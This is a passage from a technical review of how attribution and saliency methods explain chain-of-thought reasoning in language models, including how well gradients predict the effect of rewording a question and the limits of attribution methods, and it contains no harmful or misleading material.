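Running the model separately for every token would be slow, so MIST estimates both scores from gradients and then combines them. It estimates necessity with gradient × input, applied to the model's internal states instead of its embeddings.

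When Zhao and colleagues used MIST to keep half the tokens in GSM8K traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. An attention-based method kept only 22% of the numbers. The hand-picked "relevant tokens" in the 2023 study were also mostly numbers and operations, though they came from the question rather than the trace.

The researchers next trained each model on its own shortened traces and tested its accuracy. The table compares MIST with TokenSkip, which uses a separate model to score tokens, and with the gradient norm at one internal layer. It shows the average change in accuracy relative to training on full traces, with the reduction in generated text in brackets.

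| Model and benchmark | MIST | TokenSkip | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | −2.4 (21%) | −4.3 (20%) | −11.9 (9%) |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −1.3 (13%) | −2.1 (10%) | −9.2 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | +5.3 (9%) | −4.1 (10%) | −6.6 (4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | +1.2 (11%) | −2.3 (14%) | −3.8 (7%) |

The paper gives these changes as relative percentages in one place and percentage points in another, so their exact size is uncertain. The order of the methods is still clear, and the gradient norm did worst in every row. The 2023 study used the same kind of score on embeddings, so this result is a reason for caution about that study, though not a direct test of it.

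Accuracy after retraining is also only indirect evidence of what the original model depended on. The retrained model has learned to write shorter traces, and the tokens that are useful for training may not be the ones the original model used.

### Influence between steps in right and wrong traces

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect traces for the same questions. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the token being explained. They took the absolute value of each product, scaled these scores so that they summed to 1 across each token's sources, and averaged them over steps.

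Correct and incorrect traces differed in two ways across several reasoning models. In the early layers, incorrect traces depended mostly on the current step and much less on the question and earlier steps. In the late layers, the final summary of an incorrect trace depended mainly on itself and the last few steps, while the summary of a correct trace also depended on several earlier steps.

Xu and colleagues then used a method called StepFlow to counteract both patterns without retraining the models. In the early layers, StepFlow sets a minimum share of attention for the question or earlier reasoning. If that text receives 5% of a token's attention and the minimum is 20%, StepFlow multiplies the text's attention weights by four and takes the added 15 percentage points from the current step. In the late layers, it adds a small amount of each step's average internal content to the first token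 of the next step.

Accuracy rose in all 36 combinations of six model settings and six benchmarks, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| | AIME 2025 | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| | MATH-500 | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.0% | 79.5% |

StepFlow took about 35% more computation. For the 32-billion-parameter model, using the same amount for longer traces raised the average AIME score from 63.8% to 65.0%, while StepFlow raised it to 70.6%. Voting among eight separate traces reached 70.2% with eight times the original computation.

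These gains show that the change helps, but not that weak links between steps caused the original errors. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence "suggestive". StepFlow worked best when they applied it only to the first and last quarters of the layers, which counts in favour of a causal link.

They also report that 72% of the corrections involved forgotten premises or arithmetic results that the model failed to carry forward. That breakdown is hard to interpret because it covers only the 60 problems in the two AIME competitions, many of which the unmodified models could already solve.

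### Do the methods agree?

The methods agree only weakly on which steps matter. *Thought Anchors* used resampling, attention and masking to measure how much each sentence influences later sentences in the same traces. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for attention and 0.20 for masking. The correlation for masking rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

The paper calls these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair, but at a correlation of 0.20, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other, so the top sentences by masking could easily differ from those by resampling.

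MIST has the same problem within a single method. Across 100 mathematics traces, its rankings of tokens by necessity and by sufficiency had an average correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by each score overlapped by 28%, while two random selections would overlap by 30%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scores complement each other. It also means that which tokens count as important depends almost entirely on the definition of importance.

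Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between direct and total effects. Once "4 × 30 = 120" is in the trace, the answer hardly depends on the earlier decision to multiply, but when the model generates a new continuation, that decision determines which calculation follows. MIST's emphasis on numbers is therefore compatible with the emphasis on planning under resampling. The two results also come from different models, and one method scores tokens while the other scores sentences.

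AttriCoT and the masking method should agree more closely, since both keep the trace fixed and disable one piece at a time. Wei and colleagues compared only the two methods' scores on the deletion test, which don't show how often the methods chose the same steps.

### Do the same steps matter after rewording?

*Thought Anchors*, AttriCoT, MIST and the step-flow study do not test whether the same steps stay important when the question is reworded. Their findings about types of content might carry over, since a model will probably plan and calculate with either wording, but a rewording could change which plan it uses.

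The resampling method could be adapted for such a test. *Thought Anchors* already matches sentences by meaning across continuations, so researchers could also match them across two wordings and compare their importance. They would also need separate traces from a single wording as a baseline, to show how much importance varies from sampling alone.

A typical trace in that study had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each covering about half the trace on average, one trace would require generating about 30 million tokens. AttriCoT would need far less computation, but it could compare only the direct effects within traces the model had already written.

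## Can a gradient foresee how a rewording will change the answer?

A gradient can predict how a very small change to the embeddings will affect the next token, but a rewording is usually too large a change for that prediction to be reliable. Questions with stable attributions might still tend to get stable answers, but no published study appears to have tested this for chain-of-thought reasoning.

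### The first-order estimate

Let *f*(*x*) be the lead of "no" over "yes", which is the difference between their logits when the question has the embeddings *x*. If a perturbation adds δ to the embeddings, the gradient gives the estimate

*f*(*x* + δ) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*)·δ.

Suppose that "no" leads "yes" by *f* = 0.1 and that the gradient of *f* with respect to one token's embedding is (1, 0). Adding (−0.05, 0) to that embedding should cut the lead to 0.05, so the answer stays "no". Adding (−0.2, 0) should put "yes" ahead by 0.1. By this estimate, the shortest shift that can change the answer has length *f*/‖∇*f*‖ = 0.1.

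A saliency score gives only the slope in this ratio, so a smaller score does not mean the answer is more robust if its lead has shrunk by the same proportion.

The estimate assumes the model is linear near *x*. For a smooth function, halving δ halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the estimate is accurate if the embedding noise is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model, and the gradient alone does not show when δ is too large.

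The estimate can fail badly even for a function of one variable. Suppose the lead of "no" is 5 for every *x* up to 0.9, falls in a straight line to −5 at *x* = 1.1, and stays there. The slope at *x* = 0 is zero, so the estimate for *x* = 2 is 5, but the actual lead is −5 and the answer has changed to "yes". A secant slope between the two points would capture the change, but calculating it requires running the model at *x* = 2, which already gives the answer.

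### Four combinations of attribution and answer

The same function can produce every combination of a steady or changed attribution with a steady or changed answer.

| | Same answer | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same attribution | *x* goes from 0 to 0.5: lead stays at 5, slope stays at 0 | *x* goes from 0 to 2: lead falls from 5 to −5, slope is 0 at both ends |
| Changed attribution | *x* goes from 0 to 0.95: lead falls from 5 to 2.5, slope goes from 0 to −50 | *x* goes from 0.95 to 2: lead falls from 2.5 to −5, slope goes from −50 to 0 |

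If neither the attribution nor the answer changes, the model probably treats the two wordings alike, as Wu and colleagues hoped to find in 2023. This stability need not be a good sign, because a model that answered "no" to every coin question would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

A steady attribution is misleading if the answer changes anyway. This can happen when the original answer scored only slightly higher than the next one. It can also happen when the chain of thought contains a misreading of the reworded question, while the question's direct effect on the answer stays the same.

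A changed attribution can be harmless if the answer stays the same, for instance when "not" now carries the meaning that "not flip" carried before. It can also be a sign that the answer is close to changing. At *x* = 0.95, "no" still leads by 2.5, but a further shift of 0.05 would erase the lead.

When both change, the model has probably interpreted or solved the question differently, and the scores may help find the word responsible. The calculation should then compare "no" with "yes" for both wordings, so that both sets of scores explain the same quantity.

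### From swapping a word to rewording a sentence

The simplest change to a text replaces one token with another in the same position. For this change, δ is the new token's embedding minus the old one's. If the old token's embedding is (1, 2), the new one's is (2, 1), and the gradient of the logit for "no" is (3, −1), then δ is (1, −1) and the predicted rise in the logit is 3 + 1 = 4. HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking language models, uses this calculation to estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient.

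Later methods use such estimates as a rough guide. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make models malfunction, notes that the estimates become inaccurate when the new token's embedding is far from the old one's. It therefore searches only among nearby tokens, while two earlier methods compensate by testing large batches of candidates.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for a token, then ran the model on each and kept the most damaging one. These swaps disrupted the output of all six models more than random swaps in the same positions did. However, the researchers kept the most damaging of 50 candidates for the attack but tried only one random token for the control, so the comparison does not show how well the gradient ranked the candidates. A fairer control would keep the most damaging of 50 random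 tokens.

A rewording may not even have a well-defined δ. The table shows part of the coin question lined up with its rewording, with each word and punctuation mark as one token.

| Position | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | . | Ray | does | not | flip | the |
| Reworded | , | but | Ray | does | not | . |

Subtracting the embeddings position by position would treat "not" as a replacement for "flip". Matching the words by meaning avoids this but leaves out the effect of moving them. Chan and colleagues had the same problem with typing errors and synonyms, which can change the number of tokens. Cutting both texts to 128 tokens made them the same length but did not line up the words. They therefore used only perturbations that kept the number of tokens the same in tests that swapped internal values between the two versions.

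### The estimate applied to reworded prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found a way around the mismatch. They used the model's hidden state *h* at the last position of the prompt, which has the same size however long the prompt is. If Δ*h* is the difference between the hidden states for two prompts, the first-order estimate of the change in the correct answer's log-probability cannot exceed

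‖∇log *p*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

They calculated this product for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. The models answered without reasoning first. Within each model series, a larger average product was associated with greater sensitivity, measured as the share of template pairs where the model was right with one template and wrong with the other.

This is the closest existing evidence that gradients carry information about robustness to wording, but each series contained only two or three models. The comparison was between whole models, so it does not show which questions are at risk. Calculating the product also requires running the model on both prompts to get Δ*h*, and by then the answers are already available.

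Liu and Chu call the product an upper bound on the change in log-probability, but they dropped the remainder, so the product bounds only the linear estimate. For the one-variable function at *x* = 0, the supposed bound is zero, although the lead changes by 10. They also assume that prompts with the same meaning are close together inside the model, but in Llama-3.2-3B the length of Δ*h* grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. They acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

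In another test, they replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. On one benchmark, this reduced Qwen1.5-4B's average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. The difference in hidden states therefore carries much of the effect of the wording. But two calculations that share a late internal state will usually produce similar outputs, so the result is weak evidence about the gradient's accuracy.

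Typing errors usually produced a larger Δ*h* than formatting changes, and paraphrases produced the smallest, which fits the greater damage typing errors do in behavioural tests. In nine of the 11 models, the template also explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did. This gives some support to the concern that rewording the shared examples, rather than the test questions, shifted the average scores in the 2023 study.

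### Small changes in long traces

A perturbation small enough for the linear estimate to apply can still have large effects when the model writes a long text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark, so greedy decoding gives the same text every time only if the arithmetic is also identical.

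The outputs began to differ where two tokens were tied or almost tied. On 100 GSM8K problems, 59 of TinyLlama-1.1B's outputs differed, and in 30 of those the top two logits at the critical token were exactly equal. In matched outputs that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9. Comparing this gap with the size of the perturbation therefore works well for a single token.

A long trace will probably contain near ties. In Du and colleagues' tests, the gap was below 0.001 at roughly 1% of tokens. If such near ties occurred independently, a trace of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a trace of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly contain several. Once the two runs choose different tokens, a gradient computed on the first trace no longer describes the second.

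Different text often leads to the same result. Only 26.2% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote for one coding benchmark were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same outcome when tested. On GSM8K, however, 19% of the model's answers changed between right and wrong.

Reasoning models may be more affected by this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that accuracy varied more for reasoning models than for others. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation in the probability of the top token. Researchers who compare two wordings under greedy decoding should therefore keep the hardware and number format fixed, or they will attribute some changes to wording that were caused by rounding.

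Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added random noise of a fixed size directly to the prompt's embeddings. The model's hidden states on the original and perturbed runs separated in sudden jumps rather than gradually, although the distance between them stayed within limits.

### The missing test

None of this shows whether attribution stability predicts answer robustness in practice. Studies of paraphrasing have measured one or the other, but not both. Subramanian and colleagues found that paraphrasing made their attributions less accurate, but they kept the chatbot's replies fixed. Sakib and colleagues recommend using unstable explanations to detect faults in a model's behaviour, but their results do not link instability to changed answers. Faghih and colleagues counted changed answers but did not compare them with attributions.

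Some internal signals predict wrong answers. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) tracked a measure of instability while Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 300 GSM8K problems. The measure's peak was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time, or 61% when only the first 50 tokens were used, where chance is 50%. This accuracy is modest, and it applies to errors on one wording rather than changes in the answer between wordings.

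A useful test would have to predict whether a new wording will change the answer before the model is run on it. Comparing the attributions for two wordings doesn't do this, because it requires running the model on both, which already shows whether the answer changed. Researchers could instead use the attributions for the first two wordings to predict whether a third will change the answer. They should also check whether the attributions predict this better than the gap in score between the model's top two answers, which is much easier to calculate.

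### A bound over many reasoning steps

In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), Wang and colleagues take a more theoretical approach. They assume a limit on the slope at every input, instead of using the slope at just one, and then follow a perturbation through *K* reasoning steps.

In their model, *x* is a single vector that represents the whole question, and *f* now stands for one reasoning step. Each step combines the question with the previous hidden state:

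*h*₁ = *f*(0, *x*), and *h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *x*).

They assume that *f* is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate:

‖*f*(*h*, *x*) − *f*(*h*′, *x*′)‖ ≤ γ‖*h* − *h*′‖ + *C*‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Each step multiplies a difference in the hidden state by at most γ, and a difference in the question adds at most *C* times its size. γ is also assumed to be below 1, so each step shrinks the difference carried over from the previous one.

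Now add δ to the question, and let εₖ be the resulting difference in the hidden state after step *k*. The assumption gives

‖εₖ‖ ≤ γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + *C*‖δ‖.

Both runs start from a hidden state of zero, so the difference between them is at most *C*‖δ‖ after one step, *C*(1 + γ)‖δ‖ after two, and *C*(1 + γ + γ²)‖δ‖ after three. This bound grows with every step because the perturbed question enters the calculation again each time, but it levels off at *C*‖δ‖/(1 − γ).

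The published result, Theorem 1, has an extra term:

‖ε_K‖ ≤ (*A*γᴷ + *C*(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ))‖δ‖,

where *A* is the largest possible value of ‖ε₁‖/‖δ‖. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bound falls as the number of steps grows, so that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation. Rearranging the bracket shows when that is true:

*C*/(1 − γ) + (*A* − *C*/(1 − γ))γᴷ.

The bound rises with the number of steps *K* if *A* is less than *C*/(1 − γ), because γᴷ shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. This condition holds whenever γ is between 0 and 1, because the first step starts from the same hidden state in both runs, so *A* is at most *C*, which is less than *C*/(1 − γ).

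The extra term seems to come from a slip in the proof. The proof works back through all *K* steps to ε₀, the difference before the first step, and then replaces ε₀ with ε₁ without reducing the number of steps. Starting from ε₁ leaves only *K* − 1 steps. The table gives the coefficient of ‖δ‖ when *C* = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Steps | Published formula, *A* = 1 | Corrected formula, *A* = 1 | Published formula, *A* = 4 |
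|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last column falls, and the definitions rule it out because *A* exceeds *C*. The published inequality is still true, though looser than necessary, but the claim that more steps tighten it does not follow. Wang and colleagues kept both the theorem and the claim in the version published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

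The claim could still hold if the first step, in which the model reads the question, is far more sensitive than the later ones. That is reasonable, but it requires a different theory, in which the first step does not use the same *f* as the later steps.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that even endless reasoning cannot remove the effect of a perturbation. If the answer survives whenever the final difference is at most *R*, the limit of the theorem guarantees safety for

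‖δ‖ ≤ *R*(1 − γ)/*C*.

The guarantee does not cover larger perturbations, but an upper bound cannot show that they will change the answer. The conclusion may well be true, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Do real models satisfy the assumption?

Written reasoning breaks the Lipschitz condition wherever two tokens are nearly tied. Two hidden states can be arbitrarily close and still lead greedy decoding to choose different tokens, so no constant limits how much the next step changes relative to the distance between them. Du and colleagues found divergence after tiny rounding differences, as one would expect from such jumps. Jaca and colleagues also found that the attention and feed-forward parts of a Transformer amplify perturbations, while its normalization and residual connections counteract this. Their finding that the distances stay bounded is weaker than a γ below 1, which would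 also keep the effect of a tiny perturbation tiny.

To defend the assumption, Wang and colleagues treated the inequality as an equation and fitted it to differences between answers. Their estimates of γ were below 1 for all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. But the inequality is supposed to hold for every possible pair of states, and a fit to typical cases cannot establish that. In the theory, γ is also a fixed property of the model, yet the estimate for Qwen3-8B was 0.754 on one dataset and 0.015 on another.

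The estimates do not match the observed robustness. According to the theory, a model with a larger γ should be less robust if *C* stays the same. On all three datasets, Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had a much larger γ than Llama-3.1-8B, but its answers were more robust.

Theorem 2 applies the same argument to linear self-attention, a simplified Transformer layer. Let *X* and *H* be the largest lengths of the question vector and the hidden state, η the share of its input that each step carries over, and κ a constant that depends on the training data. With unlimited steps, the guaranteed tolerance is

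‖δ‖ ≤ *R*(1 − γ)/(η + κ*H*²), with γ = √(η² + 4κ²*X*²*H*²).

With η = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and both lengths equal to 1, the tolerance is 0.77*R*. Doubling *X* lowers it to 0.60*R*, and doubling *H* lowers it to 0.40*R*. The theory therefore gives weaker guarantees for longer vectors. A version for ordinary attention has the same form.

### Experiments with different prompts

The validity of the experiments does not depend on the theorems. Wang and colleagues gave a model each question with 11 to 29 different prompts, collected from three automatic methods for improving prompts. They measured output fluctuation, the entropy of the answers divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if every prompt leads to the same answer and 1 if every prompt leads to a different one. If 16 prompts split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit and the maximum is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the fluctuation is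 0.25.

| Model | MATH: accuracy | MATH: fluctuation | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: fluctuation | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 11.2% | 0.622 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 41.0% | 0.350 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 64.8% | 0.158 | 44.8% | 0.292 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2% | 0.097 | 46.9% | 0.162 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

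The two models trained to write long reasoning traces were the steadiest on every dataset. They were also the most accurate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of better training. The number of prompts slightly affects the measure, since an even split between two answers gives 0.28 with 12 prompts but 0.23 with 20. This does not explain the pattern, because the models ranked in the same order when all four received identical prompts.

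Fluctuation also correlated positively with three internal measurements: the spread of the prompts' embeddings (0.619), the length of the input embedding (0.506) and the length of the hidden state (0.229). Hidden-state length accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Each calculation pooled questions from different models, so a correlation could arise just because a less steady model happens to have longer embeddings.

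For each question, Wang and colleagues chose the prompt with the smallest product of the two lengths. In six comparisons, this method gave the highest accuracy four times and tied for the highest twice. Its largest gain over the next best method was 4.7 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA. The lengths may therefore be somewhat useful in practice, but the method has to run every prompt first, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than how steady the answers were.

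Differences in question difficulty and model ability make it hard to tell whether writing more steps makes answers steadier. Fluctuation generally fell as the number of steps rose, except that one-step traces were already fairly steady because they mostly came from easy questions. Wang and colleagues note that models write more steps for harder problems. Harder problems should make answers less steady, so difficulty would tend to hide a benefit of longer reasoning. But the results pooled all four models, and if the stronger models wrote more of the long traces, their ability could have produced the fall.

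In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to reason in exactly *K* steps, from 1 to 16. Fluctuation fell at first and then levelled off. This is better evidence because the researchers chose how many steps to request. However, the models did not always comply, so the researchers grouped the traces by their actual number of steps. Difficulty and ability could therefore again influence which group a trace fell into.

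All these experiments changed the instructions around the question but not the question itself. Some of the prompts may also have been better than others, so a changed answer could reflect better instructions. The results suggest that answers vary less across prompts when the reasoning is longer, but the experiments did not test whether longer reasoning keeps an answer the same when someone rewords the question.

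## How far can attributions be trusted?

Correctly calculated saliency scores can still give a false impression of what a model depends on. Scores that stay stable when a prompt is reworded are therefore weak evidence that the model's processing is stable, because their stability may have little to do with what the model learned.

### Methods that rank the same words differently

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

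The researchers then compared six methods, including four that use gradients. For text, they trained an LSTM, a type of network that predates current language models, to sort news articles by topic. They looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of a typical text. Plain gradients and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words on average, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

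A stricter measure counts only the words that both methods give the same rank, and it was below 10% for most pairs of methods. These low scores overstate the disagreement, because two methods can pick the same words in a different order and score zero. This happens if one method ranks four words as "flips", "not", "heads", "up" and another ranks them as "up", "flips", "not", "heads".

Gradient methods agreed more with each other than with KernelSHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on many altered versions of an input. All four methods in the 2023 study were gradient methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

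Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary reason, such as having a favourite method, or had no way to decide.

More recent measurements on language models are also mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features, rather than words, on film reviews. The scores from integrated gradients, another gradient method and SHAP had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none had a correlation above 0.04 with the weights of a small classifier that used the same features.

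*DMDIntel* (2026) compared word rankings from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on a few sentences. Integrated gradients matched the reference words worst, and the paper's own method matched them best. These examples illustrate that the methods can disagree, but a few chosen sentences cannot show which is better in general.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues in response that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. For example, the two-number embedding used earlier had a gradient norm of 4 and a gradient × input of 1, and both were correct. Disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and kind of perturbation.

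This is a good defence of the methods, but it makes claims about a model's "focus" harder to test. The 2023 study predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would make a model focus more consistently on relevant tokens. It did not specify whether focus meant sensitivity to a token or the token's contribution to the answer. If the two kinds of score had disagreed, it would have been unclear which one tested the prediction.

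*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that the explanation methods agree. This could make explanations more consistent, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it cannot help explain an existing one.

### Explanations that change when the answer does not

An explanation is fragile if a small change to the input alters it while the prediction stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that explanations of image classifiers can be fragile. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites this work as one of two early attacks that manipulated saliency maps. For text, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Sinha and colleagues as evidence that word scores can be unstable under paraphrase. The 2026 paraphrase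 studies also found some large changes in ranking.

An attribution can be fragile and still be correct. In the earlier SmoothGrad example, the slope switched from 11 to −9 while the function's value rose by only 0.035, and the gradient is correct at both points. One could call the method unstable because it gives opposite explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs, or equally call the model unstable because its response to a tiny change really does reverse.

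The scores alone aren't enough to decide which description is more useful, but a separate test of the model can help. Suppose the score for "not" doubles when someone rewords the coin question. Researchers could replace "not" with "also" in both versions and record how far the lead of "no" over "yes" falls. If it falls equally in both, the answer depends on the word as much as before, even though the score has changed. If the fall also doubles, the model is probably using the word differently.

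Some abrupt changes are unavoidable when an explanation must give the easiest way to change an answer. If two different edits would each flip the answer almost equally easily, a tiny change to the input can switch which one is easier, and therefore which one the explanation gives.

Small changes to the model can also reorder the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten versions of a model by adding slight noise to its weights, then ranked the words in ten sentences by the attention each version gave them. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring words, 88% had a flip rate above 10%. "Extremely" and "poor" swapped places half the time. When additional training, rather than noise, produced the versions, only 14.5% of the pairs were unstable.

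The paper also proves a theorem that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This may apply to text, since neighbouring words such as "extremely" and "poor" carry overlapping information, but the paper describes its language-model results as preliminary because the theorem does not formally cover attention.

Separate training runs produce larger differences. *Signal or noise?*, a study of models that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of accurate models trained from different random starting points. The models may have learned different ways to solve the task, in which case their maps should differ. It is therefore risky to generalise about chain-of-thought prompting from three language models, each trained once.

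### Scrambling the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a control for attribution methods. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that reflects what the model learned should change when those weights are replaced.

Plain gradients passed the test because they changed when the weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at certain points on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

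For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began if the comparison took account of signs, but stayed high if it ignored them. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, because multiplying by the input copies the structure of the picture into the map.

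The 2023 study also ignored the signs of its scores when it averaged them. In a language model, the embeddings could affect the scores as the picture does in an image model, so tokens with long embedding vectors would tend to have large gradient × input values regardless of what the later layers had learned. The study did not include a scrambled model, which could have shown whether this happened.

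Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test itself can mislead. Random noise passes easily because two independent noise maps have almost nothing in common. The gradients of image classifiers are often noisy, which may be partly why they pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation was more faithful than plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients.

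A faithful attribution map should sometimes change little when the weights of a model's later layers are randomized. For example, if a classifier's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random, so the lake should score near zero in both cases.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a layer in the image classifier ResNet-34, the outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so similar explanations were appropriate. The residual connections in Transformers work the same way, so this objection applies to language models too.

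The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. A method that fails the test therefore needs further examination, and one that passes may still be unfaithful.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness, described earlier, and linearity, which means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain facts about a model.

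The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther off, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It further requires the baseline to extend beyond the small region around the input that the question concerns.

A model with one input is enough to show why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and we want to know whether raising the input slightly would raise the output.

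| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model *F* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Output of model *G* | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0, which is 2 for both models. But raising the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output of *F* and lowers that of *G*. Any rule that uses only the score must treat the two models alike. If it predicts a rise 70% of the time, it will be right 70% of the time for *F* and wrong 70% of the time for *G*.

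A high integrated-gradients score for "not" does not by itself show how the model's answer would change if another word replaced it when the question is reworded. The score is based on gradients averaged along a path from a baseline to the original input, and the replacement word's embedding may lie in a different direction.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee that integrated gradients succeeds, though the method may still work on some real models. Confidence in its scores therefore has to come from something else, such as tests on the model in question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, a single run at 2.1 would be enough.

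This theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. At an input of 2, the slope is 1 for *F* and −1 for *G*, which is the right answer for small changes. But *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves a different negative result that does apply to plain gradients.

Under one definition, an explanation is informative if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the set can fit random labels. A gradient is not informative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function, because functions with the same output and slope at one point can behave in almost any way elsewhere.

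Gradients do become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are also known to be small. In the earlier example, the gradient predicted that a shift of 0.05 would cut the lead of "no" over "yes" from 0.1 to 0.05. If the slope can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the error is at most ½ × 10 × 0.05² = 0.0125, so the answer stays "no". If the slope can change by 100 per unit, the error could be 0.125, which is larger than the predicted lead, so the gradient can't rule out a change of answer.

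Such limits are hard to establish for a large language model. Günther and colleagues suggest instead showing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, not only at one point. Their proofs concern models of tabular data, but generalizing from one point to its surroundings is at least as much of a problem for reworded sentences.

### Baselines and repeated facts

For integrated gradients, the baseline largely determines what the scores measure. Suppose the baseline for "Ray does not flip the coin" is "Ray does also flip the coin". Every word except "not" is the same in both sentences, so the embeddings of those words do not change along the path and their scores are exactly zero. "Not" receives the entire difference in output. With a baseline of zeros, "Ray", "flip" and "coin" can all receive nonzero scores. Both results are valid, but a reader who does not know the baseline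 could conclude from the first that who flips the coin has no effect on the model's output.

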